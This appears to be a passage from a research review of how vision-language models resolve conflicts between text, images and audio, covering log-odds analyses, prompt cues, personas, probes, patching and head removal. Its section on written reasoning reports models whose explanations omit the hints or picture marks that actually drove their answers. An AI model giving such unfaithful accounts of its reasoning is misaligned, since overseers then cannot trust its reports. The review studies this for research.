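A bare assertion affected the models' answers more than the picture did. The experiment never put the two in conflict, so it doesn't show which would determine the answer if they disagreed. But it makes it plausible that these models treat a sentence about what to expect as a report of what is there. Measuring each item's log-odds with and without the extra words, with no picture, a blurred picture and a clear picture, would show whether the words add a constant amount.

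A much weaker cue seems to behave more like a prior. In the experiment with recoloured objects, Xie and Alanwar gave no background statement and only changed "the object" in the question to "the banana". This lowered the probability of reporting the colour shown by 4 to 9 percentage points on clean photographs and by 2 to 9 points when the colours were partly faded. Naming objects that have no typical colour either had no effect or slightly raised the probability, so the drop depends on what the model associates with the name.

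A roughly constant drop in percentage points can correspond to a roughly constant shift in log-odds. If naming the banana lowers a 75% chance to 69%, the log-odds fall by 0.30. If the colour has faded and naming the banana lowers a 30% chance to 24%, the log-odds fall by 0.31. The relative loss rises from 8% to 20%, so the cue appears to get stronger even though its contribution in log-odds has barely changed. This is only an illustration, since Xie and Alanwar report probabilities, and their attempt to predict the answers from each model's own prior and evidence failed a calibration check.

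### Pictures with two readings

The duck-rabbit allows a cleaner test because the picture can be seen as either animal. Takatsuki and colleagues showed it to five LLaVA models and asked them to list every animal in the image. They supplied the opening words of the answer, "I see a", and measured the probabilities of the next token. They then added a cue to the question, either about the scene, such as "It's Easter" or "It's terrestrial", or about spelling, such as "It starts with 'r'".

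Both kinds of cue shifted the reports towards the intended animal, and the spelling cues had the larger effect. The Easter result matches one that Brugger and Brugger reported for people in 1993. But the spelling cues are a poor imitation of a background belief, because they reveal part of the answer and someone who couldn't see the picture could use them just as well.

When the picture showed only a duck, the models almost never mentioned rabbits, even with the same cues, and the reverse was true for pictures of a rabbit. Takatsuki and colleagues conclude that a cue makes the model favor one of the readings that the picture supports, rather than simply repeat whatever the cue suggests. This is good evidence that the models pass the last test, at least for cues this mild.

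This pattern may also be less special than it looks, because a cue that always adds the same amount to the log-odds would produce it. Suppose the cue adds 3 to the log-odds of "rabbit". If the ambiguous drawing starts at −0.5, the chance of "rabbit" rises from 38% to 92%. If a plain duck starts at −9, the chance rises from about 0.01% to 0.25%, a change too small to see on a graph. Testing whether the cue really has less effect on the duck requires comparing the changes in log-odds, which can be calculated from the token probabilities.

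At the drawing's usual angle the models slightly favour the duck, but a small rotation makes the rabbit more likely. Because a model might have memorised the famous drawing, Takatsuki and colleagues also generated 50 new pictures that change from one animal to the other when turned by 90 degrees. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of these reversed at some angle, and the researchers averaged over those.

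A cue can also lead the model to use a different word for the same animal. "It's Easter" mainly raised the probability of a token beginning with "b", apparently the start of "bunny". Some of that increase could come from replies that would otherwise have said "rabbit". Adding up the probabilities of all the words for each animal would keep such changes in wording from being counted as changes of animal.

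### A stated range against the trials themselves

Background can also be numerical. Ma and colleagues changed the system prompt in two ways in BayesBench, their set of estimation tasks. In both versions, they told the model that the data were noisy. In one they also told it to behave like a Bayesian observer, and in the other they gave it a range for the last ten values, such as 0.1 to 0.3.

The models' estimates moved towards the stated range, and errors generally increased when Ma and colleagues deliberately gave a wrong one. The prompt already contained earlier trials, so a correct range added little and a wrong one contradicted those examples. Yet once the prompt stated a range, which was meant to summarise the earlier trials in one line, the estimates showed much less sign of following the sequence of those trials.

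As in the result with the added words, a stated expectation outweighed one the model could have formed for itself. This may be reasonable, since a person might also trust a supervisor's summary over their own impression of ten noisy measurements, and the prompt had just said that the measurements were noisy. But the two expectations differed in content as well as source, so the experiment can't show that a stated range influences the model more than the same range would if the model had learned it.

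For numerical estimates, the test with clear and unclear evidence takes a different form. The estimate is a weighted average,

$$\text{estimate} = (1 - w)\,x + w\,\mu$$

where *x* is what the model reads from the stimulus, *μ* is the value it expects, and *w* is the weight on the expectation. Suppose the line ratio is 0.6 and the stated range centres on 0.2. With a sharp image and a weight of 0.1, the estimate is 0.56. With a blurred image, the weight might rise to 0.4, and the estimate would be 0.44. The background should therefore pull harder as the evidence gets worse, even though its contribution to the log-odds between any two candidate values stays the same. Ma and colleagues blurred the images and changed the system prompt in separate experiments. Combining the two would show whether the pull grows as it should.

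Their other addition to the system prompt is harder to interpret because it combines a statement that the data are noisy with an instruction to act as a "Bayesian observer". A model that relies more on earlier values after reading it may be responding to the information about noise or following the instruction.

### Saying that a source is unreliable

Most background of practical interest concerns trust. Billa varied the description of the altered transcript in 14,369 English and Japanese conflicts from ALME and recorded how often Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the transcript over the recording:

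| What the prompt says about the transcript | English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may contain errors, so answer from the recording | 8.1% | 30.2% | 19.0% |
| It is deliberately corrupted | 2.0% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| It is unreliable, so ignore it completely | 3.8% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| It may contain errors, so transcribe the recording first and answer from that | 19.2% | 47.4% | 33.0% |

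Billa concludes that telling the model something about the source works better than telling it what to do. The figures fit this. If so, the model resembles people, who find it hard to disregard something on request but easier once they have a reason to think it false. But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of facts from that of orders. The prompt that tells the model to ignore the transcript also describes it as unreliable, while the other prompt makes the stronger claim that it is "deliberately corrupted". A fair comparison would use the same claim with and without the order.

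There is a more serious problem with the low figure for the corrupted transcript. Each question has only two possible answers. If a transcript is wrong about the relevant detail with probability *ε*, its evidence for the answer it gives is

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 2.2 when *ε* is 10% and zero when *ε* is 50%. Above 50% it is negative, so the transcript is evidence for the *other* answer. A model that reads "deliberately corrupted", sees "two" in the transcript and has to choose between "two" and "three" could pick "three" without using the recording, which would look like perfect attention to the speaker.

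Attaching the same warning to correct transcripts would show whether Gemini uses the recording or just rejects whatever the transcript contains. If it uses the recording, it should still answer almost all of these questions correctly, as it does from the recording alone, whereas its accuracy should collapse if it just rejects the transcript. Until someone runs this control, the 80% reduction in text-following is good evidence that the wording matters, but weaker evidence that the model has switched to the recording.

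Calling the transcript corrupted had four times as much effect in Japanese as in English when measured in percentage points (24.5 against 6.1), but the effects were similar on a log-odds scale, with reductions of about 2.0 and 1.5. The reduction was still somewhat larger in Japanese, where the transcript had more influence to begin with. A loss of trust should produce that pattern, but the difference is small and was calculated from overall rates rather than the model's own probabilities, so it can't rule out a constant shift in log-odds.

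### Personas

A persona gives the model a character whose attitudes could act as background. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested how personas and pictures affect decisions to share news. They collected 500 political news items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true, and presented each with and without its picture. Four models, all now old, rated how likely a social media user was to repost the item. The prompt gave the user a personality trait, a demographic profile, or no description.

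Adding the picture raised the models' rate of sharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. These are relative increases, and the gap between them is partly due to the models sharing false items less often without the picture. Across all items, the rate rose by about seven percentage points, with a somewhat larger rise for false news. A blank picture had no such effect, so the increase depended on what the picture showed.

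The instructions may have contributed to the increase, however. The model had to reason step by step, and one step was to identify "elements in the accompanying image that support the message". A model that has just listed reasons to believe a claim will probably rate it as more worth sharing. Repeating the experiment with a neutral request to describe the picture instead would show how much of the increase remains.

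Personality clearly affected sharing, which rose when the user was described as psychopathic or narcissistic and fell when the user was described as neurotic. The neurotic profile reduced sharing of both true and false items, as one would expect from a constant bias against sharing. The models shared true news more than false news for Democratic profiles, but distinguished less between the two for Republican profiles. This looks more like a change in how much an item's truth affects sharing, although demographic details as a whole explained very little of the variation.

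These results need not mean that the models took on human prejudices, though Plebe and colleagues describe them as replicating human-like biases. The models had often refused to play an unpleasant character, so the researchers wrote every prompt in the third person and asked what the described user would do, not what the model would share. The personality profile is evidence for answering that question, so even a person with no narcissistic traits would predict that a narcissist posts more.

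Most people call a picture of a labrador a dog. Experts use narrower terms in their own field, so birdwatchers say "robin" or "crow" but still call a labrador a dog. In *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies*, Leong and Lake used the system prompt to assign two early models, GPT-4V and LLaVA, the role of an expert, then had them name pictures. GPT-4V used more specific names within its assigned field, as human experts do, but LLaVA did not.

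GPT-4V's answers also changed outside the persona's field. When given the persona of a bird expert, it used the plain label "dog" more often than it did without any persona, although the pictures and its ability to recognise them were the same. Learning about birds doesn't make a person worse at naming dogs, so the instruction must have done more than add a belief about birds. A better explanation is that the model was imitating how a bird expert talks, including the expert's lack of interest in dogs.

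### Case histories

In medicine, the background given to a model is usually a case history. The X-ray experiment is a poor test of whether strong evidence can overcome that background, because GPT-5 was less accurate with the X-ray alone than with the text alone. GPT-5 relied almost entirely on the text, but if it can't tell which X-rays it reads well, following the text every time is its best policy. It would count against the model if it followed incorrect text on X-rays that it reads confidently and correctly without the text. Sorting the cases by the model's confidence from the image alone would show whether this happens.

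Doctors appear to get more out of images than models do. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, both groups first answered from written cases and then received the images:

| | Text only | Text and image | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | about 40% | about 79% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 71% | about 85% | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 60% | about 67% | +0.3 |

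The doctors had more room to improve, but the difference is still large in log-odds (calculated here from the overall accuracies), which partly adjust for that. The models were better at matching diagnoses to descriptions, so they depended less on the picture.

This comparison adds images to histories. To answer the question about background beliefs, doctors and models would need to judge the same cases in the opposite order, first from the image alone and then with an accurate or a misleading history added. If misleading histories shifted doctors' log-odds as much as the models', over-reliance on the history would be a weakness they share, not one peculiar to how models combine text with images.

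In some medical tests, the patient history is the main evidence rather than background. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* used 200 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro without the pictures. A modest loss could easily go undetected with 200 cases, but the text evidently contained most of what these two models needed. To study how a history influences a model's reading of an image, researchers have to write histories that make a diagnosis more or less likely without giving it away.

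### Where the instruction stands

These experiments put their background in different places. Ma and colleagues used the system prompt, as did Leong and Lake. Billa wrote the warning next to the transcript, and Takatsuki and colleagues added their cues to the question. The placement could matter because developers often train models to prioritize system prompts over user messages.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested how an instruction's placement affects whether eight text models follow it. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt 10% to 96% of the time.

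Those rates don't isolate the effect of placement, since a model may prefer one instruction or whichever comes first. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore also put both instructions in the user's message and compared the results. Moving an instruction into the system prompt raised Gemma-4-31B's rate of following it by 45 percentage points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 29 points. Two models showed almost no effect, including Gemma-3-27B, whose prompt format joins the system prompt to the user's message.

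The effect also depended on the instruction's wording. Stressing the system prompt's authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's.

These instructions were about format and style, and a factual statement such as "Companies of this size usually sell about 60" may behave differently. Instructions could also depend on who gives them and still work like beliefs, since people take background more seriously from a senior colleague than from a stranger. But this dependence does mean that the strength of an instructed prior depends partly on its position. An experimenter who compares a system prompt in one model with a line in the user's message in another may be measuring the difference between the two positions. The experimenter can check this by putting the same sentence in both positions and measuring how far it moves the log-odds in each, with no image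 and with a clear one.

### From matching behaviour to belief

If a model passed all four tests, would it believe that companies of this size usually sell about 60? As some researchers define belief, it almost automatically would. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief in a persona as a probability inferred from the model's answers.

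In their main experiments, they showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of how a persona answers, then asked whether it would make various statements. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, at different strengths, to push it towards the persona. As in the formula for text and images, the log-odds of the persona are the sum of a prior and the evidence. Steering changes the prior, and the examples supply the evidence.

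The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answer probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. So at least one intervention on a language model, steering, adds to the evidence as a prior should, and the number of examples needed to change the model's answers shifts accordingly.

However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and the written examples in the prompt acted as evidence of which character to play. A persona in a system prompt may do the same in fewer words, or it may work more like steering. Fitting Bigelow and colleagues' formula to prompts that combine a written persona with varying numbers of examples could help to decide which. But because the formula's terms are added together, a good fit alone would not show whether the persona belonged to the prior or to the evidence.

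Either way, a good fit describes the answers but is weak evidence about what produces them. Models learn from text written by people who hold beliefs, so a model can reproduce the effects of a given background just by predicting what someone with that background would write. GPT-4V seems to be doing this when it answers as a bird expert. Takatsuki and colleagues are careful to write about what models report rather than what they perceive.

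A person's belief also affects more than the answer to one question. Someone who believes that a note is an early draft will doubt both its sales and profit figures, and will stop doubting them on learning that the draft became the final version. A researcher can easily test a model for the same pattern by telling it "The attached note is an early draft", asking about sales and then profits, then adding that the note turned out to be final and asking both questions again. If both answers shifted together and then shifted back, the model would be using the statement much as a person uses a belief, whether or not one calls it a belief. If only the sales answer shifted, the statement would just be pushing the model towards a particular answer to that question.

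## Where inside the model is the conflict settled?

When a model answers "60", it may have lost the chart's figure, or it may have kept it but given it too little influence. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording or changing the vectors that the model computes between input and answer. Experiments on open models suggest that the losing input usually remains readable inside the model, and that no single component settles the conflict.

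### Four tools and what they can show

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 to 80 in most of the models below. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The vector at the last position of the prompt, called the answer position here, produces the first word of the answer. Depth is given as a percentage of the stack, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50%.

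| Tool | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict something, such as the chart's figure, from the vectors | The information is present |
| Layer reading (the "logit lens") | Converts a middle layer's vector into word scores as if it came from the last layer | The vector already favours one answer |
| Activation patching | Copies vectors from one run into another, such as a run in which the chart shows 45 | The answer depends on what those vectors contain |
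| Head removal | Replaces a head's output with its average | The answer depends on that head |

Probes and layer readings only observe the model's activity, so they can't show that the model uses the information they find. A probe might find 40 in a model that would answer "60" with or without that information. Layer readings are also unreliable in the early layers, whose vectors may not yet be in the form that the final step expects. Patching and head removal change the model's activity, so they can show that the model uses the information. But removing any head does some damage, so a fair test also removes random heads for comparison. If removing a head doesn't change the answer, other heads may have compensated for its loss.

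Attention scores, which measure how strongly one position draws on another, are a poor substitute for these tests. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, found that two models directed about 30% of their attention to the first token of the prompt, which contains nothing useful, and that blocking this attention did no harm. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which attention falls on the right part of the image but the text describes that part wrongly. Blocking attention is more informative than measuring it. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to a picture of a fruit as the model wrote the fruit's name, accuracy fell from about 65% to 15–37%. Blocking it during the words "The fruit in the image is" did no harm, so the models were using the image as they wrote the name.

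### The losing input is still there

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned as a cat, and asked what either the picture showed or the caption said. They trained one probe to identify the picture's category and another to identify the caption's. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, both probes were highly accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question asked about. By the last layers, a third probe could detect almost perfectly whether the picture and caption matched. So when a model answered from the wrong source, the category from the right source was usually still encoded in its layers.

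The way the vectors grouped together varied. Hua and colleagues sorted them into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the pictures' categories or the captions'. On Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL's clusters matched whichever source the question asked about, and the model answered 91.7% of picture questions and 86.0% of caption questions correctly. On CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures, the clusters matched the captions even when the question was about the picture, and the model answered only 31.4% of picture questions correctly.

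Across models and datasets, the clusters' lean towards the requested source correlated with accuracy at 0.94. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the figure comes from the last layer, where the model is about to turn the vectors into an answer and cases that lead to the same answer will naturally group together. The clusters in the middle layers are better evidence that the preference forms earlier, although they don't show what causes it.

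Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked whether the image's information is weaker in the cases where the model ignores it. They showed ten models altered pictures from Visual CounterFact, such as a blue banana. Probes could detect the altered colour from 10% of the way through the models' layers, and were about equally confident whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". They also measured how far the vectors for the blue banana were from those for an ordinary one. This distance barely predicted the answer. It ranked a case where the model followed the image above one where it didn't only 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

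They conclude that these failures come from how the model settles the conflict, not from poor perception. The probes show that the model represents the colour. But a probe can detect a faint signal as reliably as a strong one, and the distance between vectors includes every difference between the two pictures, relevant or not. Neither the probe nor the distance measures evidence strength in log-odds, so a model could register blue and still get too little evidence from it to outweigh yellow.

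Their strongest predictor was the gap between the two answers' scores in the final layer, which had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the success rate across seven models. But they counted a success whenever the image's answer had the higher score in that layer, so the gap comes close to defining success.

### From the image to the answer

To test what causes the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied vectors at a single layer from the model's run on the yellow banana into its run on the blue one. Replacing the vectors at every position switched 60–84% of all answers from the colour shown to the usual one. Replacing only the vector at the answer position switched at most 1%.

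The large figure was almost inevitable, because once every vector at a layer comes from the yellow banana image, the later layers can only compute roughly what they would have computed for that image. Comparing positions is more informative. Replacing only the vectors at the image positions had nearly the full effect in most models, while replacing only those at the text positions had almost none. At the layers tested, the colour was therefore still mostly in the image tokens.

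Vankadaru and DuTell traced the depth at which visual evidence moves from the image positions to the answer position. They made greyscale copies of their pictures that defy common sense, which weakened the evidence for the surprising answer. They then copied vectors from the greyscale run into the normal run, an eighth of the layers at a time, at either the image positions or the answer position. If this lowered the surprising answer's score as much as the greyscale picture did, the evidence was at those positions in those layers.

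In the first eighth of the layers, the whole effect came from the image positions. In the late layers, most of it came from the answer position. A crossover was inevitable because the evidence starts in the image and ends up in the answer, but its depth is informative. The crossover occurred at a depth between 53% and 74% in all eleven models. It was earliest in Llama-3.2, the cross-attention model, and latest in Fuyu, which has no image encoder.

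This probably explains why patching the answer position did nothing in the banana experiment. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched LLaVA-1.5 at about 42% of its depth or earlier, but Vankadaru and DuTell found that the evidence reached the model's answer position at about 58%. The patches may therefore have failed because they were applied too early, and not because the method is unsuitable for vision-language models, as *Arbitration Failure* suggests. Timing could also explain why patching the image positions had only 70% of the full effect in Qwen2-VL-7B and 81% in the smaller InternVL2. These two models were patched at the deepest layers, so some of the evidence may already have left those positions.

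Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the analysis with pictures that agreed with the model's expectation. In all nine models they compared, the evidence crossed over at nearly the same depth as with conflicting pictures, so conflicts don't seem to trigger a separate process. This fits the formulas in which the evidence and the prior add up, because such a model doesn't need to detect a conflict to resolve it. The probes found that the vectors record disagreement between picture and caption, but that information may not affect the answer.

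### Sound that doesn't reach the description

Information about sound can also be present inside a model but missing from its answer. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) swapped the soundtracks of short videos and asked models to describe what they saw and heard. A language model scored the descriptions against human-written captions. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the main model tested, scored 60% on sound with the original soundtracks and 23% with the swapped ones. In one case it described the "clear and distinct" sound of a helicopter that was visible in the video but absent from the soundtrack.

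Layer readings at the audio positions produced words such as "keyboard" and "horse", often in Chinese. By a similar scoring method, these words captured 61.4% of the sounds, compared with 23% for the model's descriptions. The gap probably exaggerates the loss, because a long list of words is more likely to include the right sound than a short description. But the readings included some sounds that the descriptions left out, so the model did fail to use information it had.

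The researchers then blocked the description's words from drawing on the video, nine layers at a time. Doing this in the last layers improved the descriptions of mismatched sound by about half. Blocking the audio there made them up to 50% worse, so the sound had some influence on the text. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that vision actively suppresses sound. A simpler explanation is that each input adds evidence for different words, in which case removing the video would improve the descriptions of the sound even without suppression.

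They suspect that the preference comes from training centred on images. As evidence, they gave the same video to Qwen2.5-VL, which receives no audio, and had it predict each next word of Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions. For words about sounds, the actual word was among its top three guesses 85% of the time. This probably overstates how much the descriptions depend on vision, since Qwen2.5-VL also saw the preceding words, and "barking" is easy to guess after "I hear a dog".

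### What happens when heads are removed

If a few heads carried the image's evidence to the answer, removing them should switch the answer to the one the prior favors. Vankadaru and DuTell used half of their conflicts to find the 20 heads that added most to the image's answer, then tested each model without those heads on the other half. Removing them reversed 4–25% of the answers that had followed the image in every model except Gemma 3, where it reversed 1.8%. Removing random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%.

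Tripling how far each of these heads departed from its average output changed 12–33% of the answers that had followed the prior across nine models. On a second set of conflicts, however, the chosen heads had a larger effect than random ones in only five of the nine. The heads matter, but most answers that follow the image stay the same without them. Removing information earlier in the model had a larger effect. In three LLaVA models, deleting the 256 directions of greatest variation in the image tokens' vectors reversed 34–42% of the answers that had followed the image, but only 3–5% of those that had followed the prior.

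Removing heads that carry text can have a much larger effect. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models to describe, for example, "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. They used only pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more, they gave the prompt's number in up to 80–90% of cases, and one described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident in their own counts when there were more objects, so weaker visual evidence probably explains part of the increase.

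The researchers removed each head in turn and ranked the heads by how many answers switched to the true number. They then removed the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models:

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the prompt's number, no heads removed | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Repeats it, random heads removed | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
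| Repeats it, chosen heads removed | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true number, no heads removed | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gives the true number, chosen heads removed | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The same heads mattered when the prompt named a false colour. Removing them lowered the share of answers that followed the prompt from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The effect therefore doesn't depend on choosing heads that happened to suit the counting questions.

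Many of these heads are in the first layer, before much image information can have reached the text. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which use the same underlying language model, share five of their top ten. This suggests that the tendency to repeat the prompt comes largely from the language model. It also raises the possibility that removing the heads has much the same effect as deleting the number from the prompt. In the formula for text and images, that would reduce the text's evidence and leave its weight unchanged. One could test this by removing the heads and asking the model what number the prompt mentioned. If it still answered correctly, the heads would be affecting how much the number counts, not just whether the model can read it.

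The router head, identified by Hua and colleagues, is the best candidate for a component that chooses between sources. They multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by values from −10 to 10. Some heads always promoted the picture's answer and others the caption's, but a router head promoted the answer from whichever source the question asked about. Multiplying one router head's output by ten raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, another set of small pictures, from 34.5% to 44.5% for picture questions, and on Pascal VOC from 86.0% to 92.3% for caption questions. It lowered accuracy on captions about birds' colours from 78.1% to 73.2%.

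A tenfold increase is far outside a head's normal range, so these gains show what the head can do, but not necessarily what it normally does. Turning router heads down gives better evidence of their usual role, and doing so made the model's choice between picture and caption closer to random. But the model still answered more than half of the CIFAR-10 picture questions incorrectly after the tenfold increase, so the amplified head can account for only part of the choice. The experiment covered only one model.

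### What carries over between models

Models differ in how late they commit to an answer. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, compares two models with opposite preferences. On its dataset of contradictory pictures and statements, CLEVR-CONFLICT, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the picture in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Layer readings showed LLaVA settling on an answer in the middle of the network, while Qwen's leading answer flipped sharply in the late layers. Two other studies found a similar difference:

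| Study and measure | LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT (v1.6) | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Vankadaru and DuTell: evidence reaches the answer position | 57–58% of depth | 73% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues: layer reading first favours the colour shown | 40–42% of depth | 71% (Qwen2-VL-7B) |
| CLEVR-CONFLICT: layer reading settles on an answer | Middle layers (v1.6 only) | Late layers (Qwen2.5-VL) |

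The later commitment in Qwen is probably real, since the studies used different pictures and methods. The 40–42% figures may be too low, because they record the first time the colour shown led for two layers in a row, and an early lead can be noise. A late commitment also doesn't mean that the image wins. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 committed at similar depths, 60% and 66%, but the image won 96% of the colour conflicts in LLaVA-OneVision and 58% in InternVL2.

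The CLEVR-CONFLICT experiments also replaced the output of the MLPs around the point of commitment, which reversed 73.3% of Qwen's answers that had followed the text but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The paper attributes the gap to processing that is concentrated in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA. Another possible reason is that Qwen followed the text in at most a fifth of the conflicts, and in many of those it may have favored the text only slightly, making the answers easy to reverse. LLaVA followed the text in most conflicts, probably including many where it favored the text strongly. Comparing cases with similar log-odds would show whether the models differ in how concentrated their processing is.

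The image's evidence reaches the answer in the second half of the network in every design that Vankadaru and DuTell tested, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found the heads that favour the prior there too. But the share of the evidence that travels through the question's tokens ranged from almost none in Fuyu to more than half in Gemma 3. The important heads also differ between models, so a researcher can't assume that a head found in one model has a counterpart in another.

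### Does written reasoning show which input the model used?

Most users can't inspect a model's vectors, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning cites the chart, the chart may have driven the answer, or the model may have produced a plausible explanation for an answer it reached another way.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of each answer as 18 models reasoned. The final answer was often already the most probable before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and later steps mostly made it more probable. On maths problems with diagrams, cutting the reasoning short barely changed the accuracy of ordinary models, while models trained to reason kept improving as they wrote more. The later reasoning of ordinary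 models is therefore weak evidence of how they reached their answers.

The researchers also added misleading text hints to problems that the models could solve from the image. Models trained to reason mentioned the hints more often, but their long explanations could still seem based on the image when the answer had followed the hint.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, compared what models followed with what they mentioned. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon and added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong option, either alone or with a text hint endorsing the same option. These are the results for 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without the marks or the hint:

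| | Marks only | Marks and text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 | 49 |
| Did so without mentioning the marks or the hint | 40 | 6 |

With the hint, the model disclosed more in its explanations, but its answers got slightly worse. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern on this task. An explanation that mentions a misleading input is therefore not evidence that the model resisted it.

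The explanations were also selective. Of the 49 wrong answers given with both marks and hint, 35 came with explanations that mentioned only the hint. The marks alone had produced 44 errors, so their absence from an explanation is poor evidence that they had no effect. These explanations may still be right about the hint, which could have been enough by itself.

A model can describe an image correctly and still give an answer that isn't based on that description. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars, and told them to list the candidates first. On one set of photographs, the models still gave a single answer in between 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 85% (Mistral Small 3.2) of cases. Some of these answers may be reasonable guesses about which car the user meant, but the written list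 often had little effect on the answer.

In other cases, the model's written reasoning drives the answer. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted a false statement about the image at the start of ten models' reasoning. On everyday scenes that the models could otherwise interpret correctly, accuracy was 94% after a neutral statement and 50% after a false one, although the image was still available. When the evidence was text instead of an image, accuracy after a false statement was 86%. The models that accepted the false statement still attended to the image but almost never questioned the statement. So a model that misreads the chart in its first sentence may then rely on that sentence instead of the chart.

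Researchers can treat written reasoning as a prediction about which input matters, and test it by altering that input.

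## Can a user choose which input the model follows?

The simplest way to choose an input is to tell the model which one to use. A user who trusts the chart more than the note can write "Answer from the chart". If the model then replies "40", it may have followed the instruction, or it may have given that answer for another reason, as with the purple frog.

### A two-sided test

Dassen and colleagues check such an answer with two edits. FLIP changes only the chart, and the answer should change with it. STAY changes only the note, and the answer should stay the same. The table applies both to the sales example, with one model that remembers the figure 40 from training and another that follows the chart unless the note looks more plausible:

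| | Chart | Note | Correct answer | Model that remembers 40 | Model swayed by a plausible note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| FLIP | 45 | 60 | 45 | 40 (fails) | 45 |
| STAY | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 (fails) |

Both models answer the original question correctly, so a correct answer to it isn't enough to pass either half of the test. The edited number must also differ from the one in the other input. If the chart were changed to show 60 and the other input also contained 60, an answer of "60" could come from either source.

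Dassen and colleagues tested three small open models on four sets of conflicting pictures and captions. When told to use the picture, the models answered 55.5% of the items correctly on average, but passed FLIP on only 36.7% and STAY on 45.5%. When told to use the caption, they answered 84.8% correctly and passed FLIP on 78.4%. Users can therefore get these models to follow the caption much more reliably than the picture.

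Part of the drop from 55.5% to 36.7% comes from the scoring, because an item counts only if the model is right both before and after the edit. A model with an independent 55.5% chance of being right each time would pass 31% of the items. A model that relies on the picture but misreads the edited version also fails the item.

### Two new words

To improve on plain instructions, Dassen and colleagues added two words to each model's vocabulary, one meaning "use the image" and one meaning "use the text". Each word is a single vector, and training adjusts only these vectors. In addition to the usual training on correct answers, they used a loss that compares the two versions of an item. For the chart, it uses

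$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = \ln P(40 \mid \text{chart 40}) - \ln P(40 \mid \text{chart 45})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \ln P(45 \mid \text{chart 45}) - \ln P(45 \mid \text{chart 40})$$

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{old}}) - \ln \sigma(\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{new}})$$

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−x^) and *γ* is 0.1. The loss gets smaller as the edit makes the old answer less likely and the new one more likely. The two differences add up to the fall in the log-odds of 40 over 45. A fall from 5 to 1 reduces the loss, but the model still answers "40", so this training doesn't guarantee that a model will pass FLIP.

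They compared the new words with prompt tuning, which puts a learned vector at the start of the text, and LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices throughout the language model:

| Method | Trained parameters | Image request: correct | Image request: FLIP | Image request: STAY | Text request: FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | None | 55.5% | 36.7% | 45.5% | 78.4% |
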